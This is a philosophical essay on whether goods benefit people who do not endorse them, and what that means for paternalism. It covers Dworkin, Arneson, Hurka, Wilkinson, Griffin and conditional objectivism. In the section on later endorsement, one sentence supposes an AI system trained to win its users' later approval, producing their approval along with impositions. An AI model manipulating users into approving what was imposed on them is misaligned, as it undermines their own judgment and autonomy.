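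In other cases, people fail to endorse a good because of what others have done to them. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* discusses people in extreme poverty or subjection who have learned to want only what they can get. Suppose a woman's family has taught her that learning is not for people like her, and she sees no value in understanding anything beyond her household. Knowledge could still be useful to her as a means, but on the strong version it would be worth nothing to her in itself, because her family's mistreatment had left her with no interest in it.

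Dworkin did not count endorsement that comes from damaged judgment, and he could discount this woman's lack of interest in the same way. But the constraint requires her to judge that knowledge is valuable, and she still has not done so. Dworkin would have to appeal to what she would think if nobody had damaged her judgment. Arneson considered people whom injustice has harmed so badly that they would approve of their narrow lives even when calm and fully informed. They were part of why he gave up the view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences.

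### Good in itself but not good for her

The most natural reply to Arneson is that the poem is good but not good *for Samantha*. Literature is richer because she wrote it, and a critic may admire her for it, but neither shows that she benefited. The reply is even more persuasive in Kafka's case, since a novel can be a masterpiece even if its author was miserable.

Arneson answers by comparing two lives that are the same except that in one the person writes excellent poetry. He expects most people to judge the life with the poetry better for her, even if she does not endorse the achievement.

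This comparison is hard to make without counting the poem's value to other people. One way to exclude that value is to suppose that Samantha's only copy burns before anyone reads it. If her life still seems better with the poem than without it, the reason cannot be what readers gained. Another way is to use Arneson's own test of what people wish for a newborn baby. Most parents would probably be glad to learn that their daughter would write something excellent, and would hope that she recognized its worth. Both judgments fit the additive view. But some people will only slightly prefer the life with the burnt poem, or not prefer it at all, and Arneson offers them no further argument here. Love may be a better test than poetry. In Arneson's second version of the case, a Stoic Samantha disowns a loving relationship.

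The reply rests on the idea that a benefit has to mean something to the person who receives it. Philosophers call the lack of this connection alienation, and many treat it as a decisive objection to objective lists. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory of well-being has to allow for some alienation. Hedonism, for example, implies that an ascetic who despises pleasure benefits from a good dinner. The endorsement constraint does not prevent alienation either. A severely depressed man may sincerely judge that his work and his marriage are valuable but feel nothing about either. He satisfies the constraint, but he seems more cut off from his life than someone who loves her work and has a silly theory about its value.

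Resonance, meaning a fit between a good and a person's attitudes, could matter without being required for every benefit. *A robust hybrid theory of well-being* (Wall and Sobel 2020) combines subjective and objective elements and gives resonance this kind of role.

Kelley raises a related problem for the theory that something benefits a person because she judges that it does. On that theory, nothing could benefit or harm welfare nihilists, who think that nothing is good or bad for anyone. That is hard to believe of anyone who can fall in love or lose a child. The problem is less serious for Dworkin, because on his view love can benefit a person as long as she thinks it is valuable, and a welfare nihilist might still think so. Nihilists about value in general are a bigger problem for him. Suppose a student reads some philosophy and concludes that nothing has any value. From then on, according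 to the strong version, nothing in her life is good for her in itself, although she still adores her husband and is making good progress in Greek. Dworkin could question whether she really believes her conclusion, but he would again be relying on her conduct and setting aside what she says she thinks.

Arneson also tries to explain why so many people find the constraint plausible if it is false. Someone who sees no value in music is unlikely to practise or listen closely, so she will probably get little from her lessons. Endorsement usually helps a person to obtain a good, but this is a generalisation about human psychology and has exceptions. Arneson thinks people mistake it for a conceptual truth and conclude that nobody can obtain a good without endorsing it.

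The diagnosis fits some cases better than others. Many of the examples that favour the constraint describe people who neither endorse nor enjoy the activity, so it is hard to tell which absence matters. Suppose a man thinks card games are a waste of time but looks forward all week to playing cards with his brothers. It is easy to believe that the games are good for him, even though he would deny it. With prayer, however, the connection does look conceptual. Arneson can admit this about prayer and a few similar goods, but then his diagnosis doesn't explain every case that led people to the constraint. The diagnosis is also not evidence that the constraint is false, since people can believe a true thing for a bad reason.

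### What the person has to believe

Hurka later raised a different kind of objection in *A Surprisingly Common Dilemma* (2019), one that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to examples. He starts from the point that endorsing something involves believing that it is good. If painting is good only when the painter believes it is good, what exactly does she have to believe?

A painter might believe that painting is good in itself, whatever anyone thinks of it. If the endorsement constraint is true, her belief is false, because unendorsed painting has no value. Every good life would then depend on a mistake about what makes it good. Hurka thinks this would be very odd, though he does not call it incoherent.

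She might instead believe that painting is good only when the painter believes it is good. If the painter's belief is that painting is good in itself, then she thinks painting is good only for people who are mistaken about it. If the painter's belief also refers to a further belief that painting is good, we must ask what that further belief means, and so on without end. The philosopher W. D. Ross had found the same problem in 1930 in the view that an act is right only if the person does it because it is right.

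An obvious response is that ordinary people don't have such complicated thoughts. A painter thinks that painting is good and has no opinion about whether its goodness depends on her thinking so. If painting also has the objective merits it needs, her belief meets the remaining condition for it to be good, so the belief is true and there is no regress.

Hurka replies that this would be a strange belief. Whether a belief is true normally depends on facts independent of it, but this one would help to make itself true. A painter who had never heard of the endorsement constraint could easily form it. But a painter who accepted the constraint, and knew that painting had the required merits, would know that whether painting was good depended only on whether she believed it was, so there would be no independent fact for her to get right. Hurka thinks that people who accept an ethical view should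 be able to satisfy it while holding true beliefs about it, and this painter apparently could not.

This part of the argument is less secure than the rest, because self-fulfilling beliefs are common. A climber who is confident that she can jump a gap may clear it because of her confidence, and she can know this and stay confident. Hurka could answer that clearing the gap is still a fact about the jump, not about her opinion of it. The painter's case has no equivalent of the jump. Even so, the climber's case suggests that a belief can help make itself true and still be a belief.

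Hurka allows one way out of the dilemma, which is to distinguish two properties. Kant's shopkeeper, who treats his customers fairly only because it is good for business, does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. Believing that fair dealing is right would give his action moral worth, and the belief would be true, since fair dealing is right whatever he thinks. Similarly, painting might be good because of its objective features alone, and the painter's true belief that it is good might help make it good *for* her, or meaningful in her life.

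Hurka thinks this reply does not serve Dworkin and Kymlicka's purposes. If painting is good whether or not anyone endorses it, a perfectionist state has a reason to promote it even among people who see no value in it. The state might prefer that they endorse it, but could still think it better for them to spend their time on good activities than on bad ones.

Dworkin seems to have adopted this solution already, however. In a sentence from *Sovereign Virtue* that Sládeček quotes, he denied that his life could be "better for me" because of some component "I think has no value". The sentence mentions two properties, benefit to the person and value, and makes the benefit depend on a judgment about the value. It also fits the reading that endorsing friendship means judging it worth having, rather than judging that it is already a benefit.

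Hurka's objection is more damaging to Kymlicka's argument, which was mainly against perfectionist states, than to Dworkin's case against paternalism. Paternalists want to benefit the person they interfere with, so they fail if unendorsed painting does not benefit her. Perfectionists who want more good painting in the world, or more excellence in people's lives, are unaffected, because their aim does not depend on benefiting her.

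The escape creates two problems for Dworkin. He would have to say that Samantha's poem is good but not good for her, so his position would still rest on the same disputed judgment. He would also have to find in every benefit some value that does not depend on its being a benefit. This is easy with poetry, but it is harder to say what is good about a warm afternoon in the garden apart from its being good for the person who enjoys it. If nothing else is good about it, she would have to believe that the afternoon is good for her, and the dilemma would return. Hurka finds a similar difficulty in L. W. Sumner's theory, on which nothing is good for a person unless she judges that it is good for her. Sumner cannot easily use the escape, because he explains what is good in terms of what is good for people, and the escape requires the reverse.

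Hurka mentions one more possibility in a note and sets it aside. The required belief might be about the features that make an activity good, rather than about its goodness. A painter would need to believe, for example, that painting takes skill and shows how things really look. That belief can be true and doesn't start a regress, but it is a poor substitute for endorsement. The reluctant operagoer may agree that the music is intricate, difficult and beautifully sung, and still think the evening is a waste of her life.

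### Mistakes about how to live

Wilkinson objects that people make many kinds of mistakes about how to live and that, for some of them, the constraint either has implications nobody could believe or covers so little that it fails to rule out much of the paternalism Dworkin opposed. To sort these mistakes, he drew on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic value judgments, which a person would hold whatever the facts were, and non-basic ones, which depend on the facts.

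Imagine a father who refuses to see his daughter because he believes she stole money from him. He thinks closeness to one's children is among the most valuable things in life, but he sees no value in a relationship with a thief. The money was actually taken by a neighbour. His other children cannot persuade him of this, so they make him live in her house, where she looks after him with great affection.

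If the constraint applies to his judgment about this relationship, his daughter's love is worth nothing to him merely because he is wrong about who took some money, which is hard to believe. If it applies to his basic judgment about being close to one's children, he does endorse what he is getting, and her love can benefit him. But then the constraint is no objection to what his other children did. Many impositions would satisfy this second version of the constraint, because most people already see some value in health, friendship, knowledge and achievement. It might protect the woman who thinks opera worthless, but only if she also saw no value in music or in art more generally.

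A defender could appeal to the judgment the father would make if he knew the truth. That gives a sensible verdict, but it replaces the requirement that he actually endorse the relationship with a claim about what he would endorse. Dworkin could also accept the narrow reading and rely on other arguments, such as a right to make one's own decisions, for the cases the constraint doesn't cover. Wilkinson's conclusion would then be correct, since he claims only that the constraint cannot do as much as Dworkin wanted it to.

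### Whether integrity supports the constraint

Dworkin defended the constraint mainly by appealing to the value of integrity. In an earlier article, Wilkinson complained that Dworkin gave integrity too much weight. In 2003, Wilkinson argued that integrity doesn't support Dworkin's anti-paternalism, however much weight it has.

In the ordinary sense, people lose their integrity through what they themselves do. Someone who betrays her principles for money, for example, compromises her integrity. Other people can tempt or threaten her, but Wilkinson notes that philosophers who write about integrity do not treat it as something a third party can directly compromise. If guards carry a prisoner to a ceremony in honour of a regime he despises, he does not lose any integrity. The same seems true of a woman whom the law sends to the opera, though she may have other complaints.

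Integrity can even count in favour of interference. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin considered a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion although his convictions forbid it. Dworkin believed the man's right of autonomy entitles him to the transfusion. But the man is choosing against his critical interests as Dworkin understood them, so concern for his integrity seems to favour refusing the request. Wilkinson uses the case to show the weakness of Dworkin's argument from integrity to autonomy. People often want to act against their convictions, and leaving them free to do so does not protect their integrity.

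Dworkin's best reply is that by "integrity" he meant a fit between a person's life and their convictions, rather than integrity in the ordinary sense, and force can certainly destroy that fit. On this definition the prisoner and the operagoer have both lost something, but it is less clear that what they lost is more important than every other good. The people most admired for their integrity made great sacrifices to keep to their principles, and they are admired for doing so. A mere fit between life and convictions is not obviously as valuable, since a person could also achieve it by lowering their standards to match their life.

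Even in Dworkin's sense, integrity is a stronger objection to some impositions than to others. Wolfe (1994), in *Liberalism and Paternalism*, argues that Dworkin's case succeeds only against the less sophisticated forms of paternalism, because it focuses on profound ethical convictions. People also hold many convictions they have hardly thought about, which Wolfe says the law inevitably helps to shape. Forcing a monk to renounce his faith would leave his life making no sense to him, but a man who has vaguely supposed since school that museums are boring would suffer nothing comparable if his employer sent him to one.

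People who reject the constraint can still disagree about paternalism. Arneson goes on to defend hard paternalism in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Wilkinson does not seem to have reached the same conclusion. Kenner and Story (2026), reviewing his book *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism*, describe him as largely critical of government measures to improve adults' health for their own good, especially those that remove unhealthy options or make them more costly.

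## Weaker versions of the requirement

Someone can agree that Samantha is better off for having written her poem and still doubt that a woman who kneels to avoid a fine gains anything from kneeling. Several philosophers have tried to accommodate both reactions by proposing a weaker requirement than Dworkin's.

### Griffin's requirement

James Griffin's version requires desire rather than the judgment of value that Dworkin required. On Griffin's view, something benefits a person only if she would want it with full information and has in fact come to want it by the time she gets it. He started from informed rather than actual desires because people want many things that do them no good. Heathwood, who defends theories based on actual desires, reports that Griffin called this objection to them "overwhelming".

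Suppose circumstances push a woman who finds physics boring into a physics degree, and in her second year the subject begins to fascinate her. On Griffin's requirement, her first year of physics does not in itself benefit her, but her second year can, whatever she thought of physics at school. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends a similar view about whole lives, that what counts is how someone feels about a life while leading it, not how she would have felt about it had she never led it.

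The timing is harder to specify for achievements that people value only afterwards. In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard discusses Robert Adams's example of a woman who is cold, tired and miserable while swimming the English Channel but savours the achievement later. Adams thinks well-being consists in enjoying excellent things, and he counts the swim as something she enjoys in her life. She meets Griffin's requirement more easily, since she presumably wanted to reach the other side throughout the swim. But suppose a teacher makes a boy write a sonnet, and he doesn't care about having written it until he finds it in a drawer thirty years later. Read strictly, Griffin's requirement implies that writing the sonnet never benefited him.

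Griffin and Dworkin disagree about ordinary people because what a person desires can differ from what they judge worthwhile. A man who thinks card games are a waste of time but looks forward to them all week meets Griffin's requirement, if his desire would survive better information, but fails Dworkin's. The results are reversed for a depressed man who judges that his work is worthwhile but cannot want to do any of it. Chenju Xian and Xinggui Mao report in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* that Arneson gives Griffin the same answer he gives Dworkin, which is that a person's lack of interest can have reasons as bad as Samantha's.

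A theory based on informed desires may also count worthless things as good for a person. Woodard describes Richard Kraut's icicle fanatic, who hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. He gets no pleasure from it and isn't mistaken about icicles. He seems to meet both of Griffin's conditions, yet Kraut thinks he gains nothing. Griffin could insist that nobody thinking clearly would want this, but he would then be assuming that some things are more worth wanting than others. According to Woodard, some critics suspect every theory that relies on informed rather than actual desires of "closet objectivism". Griffin might not have minded this charge, since he wanted to retire the terms "subjective" and "objective" from the debate and said the answer was "Both" if anyone pressed the question.

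### The contented Stoic

Another way to weaken Dworkin's requirement is to apply it to a whole life rather than to each good in it. What Arneson calls the weak endorsement constraint requires a person to have some positive attitude toward some of the real goods in her life. A writer who disowns one excellent poem but is glad of her friends meets this constraint. (Hurka's weak version is a different claim, about how much an unendorsed activity is worth.) Arneson describes L. W. Sumner's book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) as an extended argument for the weak constraint. He also finds a version of the endorsement constraint in Derek Parfit, who wrote that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty have no value if they are entirely without pleasure.

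Arneson's counterexample is a second Samantha. She writes excellent poetry, and she deeply loves someone who loves her in return. But she is a Stoic who thinks that emotional attachments make a life worse, so she neither values nor wants the relationship. She is just as detached from everything else of real worth in her life. She is not unhappy, because she gets plenty of pleasure and satisfaction from other sources. The weak constraint implies that the relationship adds nothing to her well-being, which Arneson finds very hard to believe.

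Samantha's contentment matters because a defender might say that anyone with no positive attitude toward any real good would be miserable. Arneson agrees that a miserable life is a poor one, but he thinks an objectivist can explain this without the constraint. Satisfaction can be one of the goods on the list, and a good life may require a minimum of it, however well the life goes in other ways. Samantha reaches that minimum, but her satisfaction has nothing to do with her love or her poetry.

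The weak constraint has another odd consequence. Suppose a second Stoic has the same sort of relationship but takes some pleasure in what she knows about birds. She has a positive attitude toward a real good, so her relationship can benefit her while Samantha's cannot, even though both women disown their relationships for the same reason. A defender could avoid this by requiring a positive attitude toward each good, but that would bring back the stronger constraint.

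But Arneson's example may not support his conclusion that no attitude is necessary, not even desire or enjoyment. Woodard credits Guy Fletcher with the point that some goods, including friendship, consist partly of positive attitudes. Someone who deeply loves a man is usually glad when he comes home and wants to tell him things. If Samantha has these feelings, she arguably has a positive attitude toward a real good, whatever her philosophy. If she does not, it is unclear that she loves him. The example may therefore show only that a person can benefit from love without judging it valuable, though that still counts against Dworkin.

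### Attitudes that change the amount

Attitudes could also affect how much a good benefits someone without determining whether it benefits them at all. Woodard discusses hybrid theories, most of which explain well-being partly by objective value and partly by the person's attitudes. Many of them have a structure he calls joint necessity, on which something is part of a person's well-being only if it is objectively good and she engages with it in the right way, for example by enjoying or wanting it. Dworkin's constitutive view has this structure too. Woodard argues that a hybrid theory needs only holism, a broader idea on which a good's contribution to a person's well-being depends on her attitude but need not be zero if she lacks the right one.

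Suppose an activity has objective value *g*, and a woman's endorsement of it, *e*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). On the joint necessity view, its value to her is *g* × *e*, so opera with a *g* of 10 is worth nothing to her unless she endorses it. On a weaker view, its value to her is *g* × (1 + *e*) ÷ 2. Opera is then worth 5 without her endorsement and 10 with it, while quiz shows with a *g* of 4 rise from 2 to 4. Endorsement adds more to the better activity, whereas on the simplest additive view it adds the same to both. The larger increase fits the thought that loving great music does more for someone than loving a game show. But she can still benefit from being forced into something she doesn't endorse. If someone makes her give up quiz shows she fully endorses for opera she doesn't endorse at all, the value to her rises from 4 to 5.

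### Conditional objectivism

Xian and Mao want to restore the veto, but only for people whose rejection of a good would survive careful thought. They agree with Arneson that there are objective goods and that people can be wrong about what benefits them. But they object that he gives a person's attitudes no standing and that, although he counts autonomy as one good among others, he cannot draw a principled limit to paternalism. They add that a list of objective goods doesn't settle how much each is worth to a particular person. Staying alive is worth far less to someone dying in great pain than to someone healthy, and they think nobody can judge this without taking the standpoint of a reasonable person in that situation. An objectivist can probably resist this point, since the pain and the lost opportunities are facts about the patient whatever she thinks of them.

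Their 2026 proposal, conditional objectivism, begins by distinguishing four attitudes that a person can have toward a good:

- Active endorsement: on reflection she recognises that the good is valuable for her, and she wants it.
- Passive endorsement: on reflection she recognises its value for her but has no particular desire for it, perhaps out of inertia or distraction.
- Neutrality: she thinks it would bring her no obvious benefit or harm, and she does not mind whether she gets it.
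- Rejection: after reflection she judges that it has no value for her and would not improve her life.

Xian and Mao write that on Dworkin's view even a passive endorser gets no benefit. That seems mistaken, because she does judge the good to be valuable, which is what Dworkin meant by endorsement. She fails Griffin's requirement instead.

They agree with Arneson that being indifferent to a good, or not desiring it, does not cancel its benefit, but unlike him they think that some rejections do. On their view, a good on the objective list benefits a person if it also meets a negative endorsement condition: she would not rationally deny its value for her life if she were free of ignorance, distorted thinking and irrational psychological mechanisms.

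This changes Dworkin's requirement in two ways. It requires only that she not reject the good, rather than that she endorse it, and it depends on the attitude she would have rather than the one she has. If the requirement still demanded endorsement, people who would remain indifferent to a good after any amount of thought would gain nothing from it. If it still depended on actual attitudes, the first Samantha's silly aesthetic theory would make her poem worthless to her.

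The requirement then depends on what makes a rejection rational. Xian and Mao use a procedural test of how a person reached her view. She must be sincere, informed and thinking clearly, and her rejection must not come from adaptive preferences (wants that people have reduced to fit what they can get), severe psychological defences or unexamined prejudices. A substantive test would also require her reasons to be correct. Xian and Mao reject that test because it would need an independent theory of the correct reasons, and the objective list alone would then in effect settle the question.

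Peter Railton and Richard Brandt had used similar tests to work out what is good for a person. On Railton's theory, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Such theories are called ideal-adviser theories, because an improved version of the person in effect advises the actual one. Brandt held that rational desires are those that survive correction by full information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Conditional objectivism instead takes a person's good from the list, and the person's reflection can only remove items from it.

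Xian and Mao think their test is less demanding as a result, since it only requires asking whether one particular rejection would survive scrutiny, not constructing a complete ideal self. The difference may be small, because they also want the person to be fully acquainted with the good she rejects. A man who entered a monastery at eighteen cannot easily become fully acquainted with marriage, and doing so might change him considerably.

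Xian and Mao also compare their view with that of Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism but only to help people achieve goals they already have. Conly measures welfare by the satisfaction of desires. Xian and Mao share her respect for people's deepest judgments, but they keep objective goods so that they can say what is missing from the life of someone who has come to want very little because of poverty.

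### Four singers

Suppose that singing well with others is an objective good, and four people sing in the same excellent choir. The first comes because her sister gives her a lift, and has no view about whether singing is worthwhile. The second thinks it is a waste of time because his faulty hearing aid makes the choir sound dreadful. The third comes to please her husband, and has concluded after years of informed thought that only relieving suffering is worthwhile. The fourth thinks the choir is one of the best things in her life. The table shows what each gains from the singing itself, leaving aside benefits like company.

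| Singer | Constitutive view | Additive view | Negative endorsement condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | No benefit | Some benefit | Benefit, unless she would reject it on reflection |
| Rejects it from error | No benefit | Some benefit | Benefit, if he would drop his objection once he knew the facts |
| Rejects it after reflection | No benefit | Some benefit | No benefit |
| Endorses it | Benefit | More benefit | Benefit, unless she would reject it on reflection |

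The negative condition determines only whether a singer benefits, so its defenders could add that endorsement increases the benefit. The indifferent singer is a difficult case for them. Unlike Griffin's requirement, the negative condition implies that the woman who is bored by physics benefits from her first year of studying it, if knowledge of physics is a real good and she would not reject it on reflection.

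### Whether anyone would rationally reject a real good

Xian and Mao raise the objection, on Arneson's behalf, that the condition will hardly ever make a difference, because informed and clear-headed people will nearly always see the value of health, knowledge and friendship. They accept this for health, basic education and safety, but think the two theories give different answers where people disagree deeply about value. Their example is a state that disadvantages people who live alone or outside marriage in order to promote the nuclear family, on the grounds that intimate relationships are an objective good. A woman who understands the alternatives concludes that the nuclear family has no significance for her. Xian and Mao argue that if the nuclear family really is the best form of intimacy, a pure objectivist has to treat the policy as defensible in principle, whereas on their view the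 state cannot justify it merely by pointing to the list of objective goods.

This woman rejects only one form of intimacy, however, and an objectivist can say that the best form varies with temperament. The example also raises the problem Wilkinson found in Dworkin's constraint, which is whether the relevant attitude is toward a general good or a particular version of it. The condition seldom makes a difference unless it applies to particular versions, but people can then veto a particular school or form of exercise without denying the value of education or health. The singer who thinks that only relieving suffering matters is a better example, because she rejects the good itself. Some hermits and ascetics probably do the same with friendship or pleasure, so the two theories have different implications, even if only rarely.

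The word "informed" poses a more serious threat of collapse. If full information includes the fact that singing is good for the singer, nobody fully informed could reject it, and conditional objectivism always gives the same verdicts as Arneson's theory. Xian and Mao therefore have to limit the information to facts that do not already settle what is valuable for her. But then her conclusion that singing has no value for her is correct because she would reach it, so she cannot be wrong as long as she follows the procedure. Hurka made a similar complaint about the painter whose belief that painting is good helps make itself true.

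### Who decides that a rejection is distorted

Stoic Samantha shows how hard it is to keep the test procedural. Xian and Mao class her rejection of love as irrational because it rests on a "mistaken philosophical belief". But calling her philosophy mistaken means judging her reasons, which a procedural test does not do. Stoics have argued for detachment since antiquity, and she may have studied their arguments carefully. If so, she seems to pass the test, and her relationship does her no good, which is the verdict Arneson found so implausible. If she fails anyway because of her philosophy, the test is substantive. Xian and Mao concede that a hedonist or a nihilist who rejects friendship on philosophical grounds is a borderline case, but reply that Brandt and Railton have the same trouble saying how full "full information" must be.

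That reply is reasonable for a theory of well-being, which can leave some cases open. But Xian and Mao also want the condition to limit what states may do. The vagueness matters more there, because the officials who want to intervene may be the ones who judge whether a refusal is distorted. Adaptive preferences are especially easy to allege, since circumstances shape everyone's preferences. A woman from a strict religious family who turns down a university place may have adapted to a narrow life, or she may have thought about the choice more carefully than the official has. The official might also use an AI system to predict what she would endorse, but the prediction would still depend on which influences someone had decided to count as distortions. Requiring officials to prove distortion before overriding her would help, but that would be a separate rule about evidence and would not follow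 from the account of what benefits her.

### Actual convictions

Suppose nobody can persuade the man in the choir that his hearing aid is faulty, and his family makes him keep attending. Under the negative condition, he benefits from the singing every week because he would value it if he could hear it properly, even though he spends every rehearsal convinced that he is wasting his time. His complaint is justified under the constitutive view but not under the negative condition. This matters because people who want protection from paternalists are very often people the paternalists think are mistaken.

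Hypothetical attitudes can matter, as when doctors give an unconscious patient the treatment she would have chosen. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch defends the moral importance of hypothetical consent against general doubts. He separates two concerns about autonomy: non-alienation, roughly that a person's life should fit her deepest commitments, and sovereignty, roughly that she should have the final say. What someone would reject on reflection may be good evidence about her deepest commitments. But relying on it does not give her the final say, because other people can work it out and act on it while she objects. Unlike the man in the choir, the unconscious patient has no present objection to override.

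The negative condition can also override someone's actual approval. Suppose the singer who loves the choir has never thought much about why, and that full information and long reflection would make her as austere as the woman who cares only about relieving suffering. She values a real good, yet on this condition she gains nothing from it in itself. Neither Dworkin nor Arneson has to accept this. Xian and Mao could avoid it by saying that actually endorsing a real good is enough to benefit from it. They would then need to explain why her unreflective approval can secure a benefit when the man's sincere disapproval cannot prevent one.

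## Whether endorsement produced by outside influence counts

Dworkin thought that approval could come later. He allowed that a child forced to take piano lessons could later judge, correctly, that they had made his life better. He added that a child who never comes to approve of the lessons has lost little, since he can live a life that makes no use of the training.

If later endorsement can turn an imposition into a benefit, a government that wants to improve people's lives can try to produce the approval along with the improvement. An AI system trained to win its users' later approval can do the same. With this concession, the endorsement constraint would give paternalists a reason to secure people's approval, but no reason to stop imposing on them.

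Children have few settled convictions to override, but that may not be enough to limit the concession to them. In *Why Well-Being as an Educational Aim Constrains Paternalism in Schools*, Krepski (2025) starts from the premise that pupils need autonomy for their well-being, and argues that children's capacities for autonomy are as broad and important as adults'. Dworkin's reasons do not depend on age either. He asked how limited the imposition is and how the approval comes about, and an adult on a compulsory course could meet both standards as well as a child at the piano.

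It is also unclear how much the example proves. If the child grows up to love playing, the lessons may have benefited him only as a means to the playing, which he endorses while he does it. In that case nothing gained value retrospectively, since the constraint does not apply to means. A harder case is a child who gives up at twelve, never plays again, and decides at forty that the lessons were worthwhile in themselves. If his approval counts, the lessons became a benefit to him almost thirty years after they ended.

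### Endorsing a life at 30 and disowning it at 60

The piano student illustrates why Wilkinson thinks changes of mind defeat every interpretation of the constraint. At 10 he hates practising. At 30 he is a concert pianist and thinks no other life would have suited him as well. At 60 he thinks he gave his best years to showing off, and wishes he had spent them with his children. On the constitutive view, whether his career was good for him depends on which of these judgments counts.

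If his judgment at the time is what counts, the practice at ten was worth nothing in itself, the concerts at 30 benefited him, and his regret at 60 changes neither fact. This answer is stable, but it means that an imposition can take years to make up for. If practising replaced football that he endorsed and that was worth 2 a year to him, he lost 12 over six years. If playing as an adult is worth 1 a year more than what he would otherwise have done, he needs twelve years of it to make up the loss.

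The answer is less comfortable when the pianist looks back at 60 and says his career was a waste. It implies that the career was good for him because he used to think it was. Wilkinson sees a parallel with the question of whether satisfying a person's past desires makes her life go better. Richard Brandt, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon all think it does not, while Arneson once argued that it can. The parallel is imperfect. It is odd to give a woman at 50 the pony she wanted at eight, but the pianist had his concerts while he still valued them.

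If his latest judgment counts instead, the concerts lose their value to him thirty years after he gave them. His career would have benefited him if he had died at 59, and it benefits him again if he changes his mind back at 61. A friend could benefit him greatly by distracting him from thinking about his life after his fifty-ninth birthday. There is some reason to favour later judgments, since people usually know more by then, but judgment can also get worse. Parfit gives the example of poets who become worse critics of their own work as they age.

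Dworkin did not always defer to a person's latest judgment. In *Life's Dominion* he discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He supposed that before her illness she had asked not to receive life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin thought her earlier convictions still determined her critical interests, because she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska criticised this view in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), arguing that many Alzheimer's patients can still value things.

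Relying on the pianist's best-informed judgment avoids favouring either age, but it may not settle whether his judgment at 30 or at 60 should count. If he changed his mind because he learned at 55 how much his children had missed him, he knew something at 60 that he could not have known at 30. However, he may also have forgotten what it was like to play at his best. Or he may have known all the relevant facts at both ages and weighed them differently, in which case information does not decide between the judgments. One could pick whichever judgment reflects the better values, but then the facts about what is valuable settle the question and his endorsement no longer matters.

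Some philosophers think that the timing of events within a life matters in itself. Michael Slote holds this about having one's achievements in one's prime, and David Velleman explains similar intuitions by the narrative structure of a life. These claims don't settle the question in favour of the pianist at 30, because they are about when good things happen, and the pianist at 60 denies that anything very good happened.

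Judgment at the time seems the least bad answer for particular activities. It suits ethical integrity less well, because integrity depends on how he judges his life as a whole, and he has judged the same decades in opposite ways. It also leaves little room for later endorsement to count. The parents can still say that the lessons led to something their son came to value, but not that his approval at 30 made the scales he played at ten good for him.

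### Dworkin's conditions on genuine endorsement

Even on that answer, an imposed activity can start to benefit someone once she comes to value it, so it matters how she came to value it. Dworkin set two conditions. The first, as Clayton reports it, is that she must change her mind through "reflective appreciation" of the comparative merits of different ways of living. The second is that the method used to change her mind must not reduce her ability to judge those merits.

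Hypnosis and brainwashing fail both conditions. Dworkin also ruled out threats of criminal punishment because he thought they corrupt a person's critical judgment. In his view, even a sincere conversion does not count if a threat produced it. This follows from the idea of a life as a performance, in which a person must do the endorsing herself. She has not done so if someone else has in effect put the thought into her head.

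The conditions allow a good deal of influence. Clayton thinks they call for a liberal education, because people cannot compare ways of living they know nothing about. The conditions also allow subsidies but limit their size. Cheap tickets might get a sceptical woman to try the opera and think about what she heard. But if the state paid her a year's salary to attend, she might find it hard to think about anything except the money.

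Other philosophers care less about how an endorsement began. Wilkinson notes that Sumner thinks people can genuinely endorse something after non-autonomous indoctrination. George Sher, who defends perfectionism in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), relies on responsiveness to reasons, meaning roughly that a person holds her view because of the considerations in its favour and would revise it if they changed. Suppose a man grew up in a sect that drilled its hymns into him before he could read. He left at 20, has since heard a lot of other music, and can explain what is good about the hymns and what is dull. It would be strange to say that singing them at 45 does him no good because of how he first came to like them. His history is a reason to check whether he can judge the hymns, but it seems not to matter once we know he can.

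### Locke and Proast on force and belief

Dworkin's rule about threats resembles Locke's argument in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that no magistrate can produce religious belief by force. Locke's reason was that people cannot change their beliefs at will to avoid a penalty. If Locke is right, a paternalist who relies on force will never get the endorsement she needs.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690). He conceded that force cannot convince anyone directly, but he thought it could do so "indirectly and at a distance". Many people, he argued, hold false beliefs out of laziness, habit or prejudice and will never look at opposing arguments unless forced to. A moderate penalty would give them a reason to look, and the arguments would then convince them.

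Augustine had made a similar case some thirteen centuries earlier, and Wilkinson refers to him when he admits that the relation between coercion and belief is more complicated than his own argument assumes. Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, at first opposed using force against the Donatists, a rival Christian church, but changed his mind after imperial laws brought many of them into his own church. He described converts who were grateful for the laws because fear had made them examine a question they had neglected. This is later endorsement on a large scale, but the evidence for it is poor. The converts were speaking under the same laws that had converted them, and Augustine, who reported their gratitude, had campaigned against their old church.

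Proast's point about psychology is hard to deny, and it defeats the claim that force can never lead to sincere belief. Locke wrote several further letters in reply, and his better arguments addressed other problems with Proast's position. He argued that the penalties fell on dissenters rather than on people who had failed to consider the arguments, so a dissenter who had studied the matter for years was penalised while a conformist who had never thought about religion was not. He also argued that every ruler thinks his own religion is true, so Proast's principle would equally justify the king of France in penalising Protestants.

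The first of these replies shows that it matters what an imposition penalises. When a dissenter can end the penalty by conforming, he has a motive to find the official arguments convincing, which is the kind of interference with judgment that worried Dworkin. When the penalty is only for failing to turn up, he has no such motive. A law that requires a woman to attend the opera every week applies equally whether she comes to love it or hate it. Her judgment may therefore be less distorted than that of Proast's dissenter, even though she is forced to go. Most compulsory schooling is similar, at least where pupils can get good marks for arguing that the set book is overrated. Dworkin's exclusion of all conversions under threat therefore looks too broad.

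### Whether the limits are arbitrary

Christopher Wolfe argues more generally in *Liberalism and Paternalism* that Dworkin's limits on later endorsement are arbitrary once Dworkin has conceded that it can count, since the law helps to shape people's convictions anyway.

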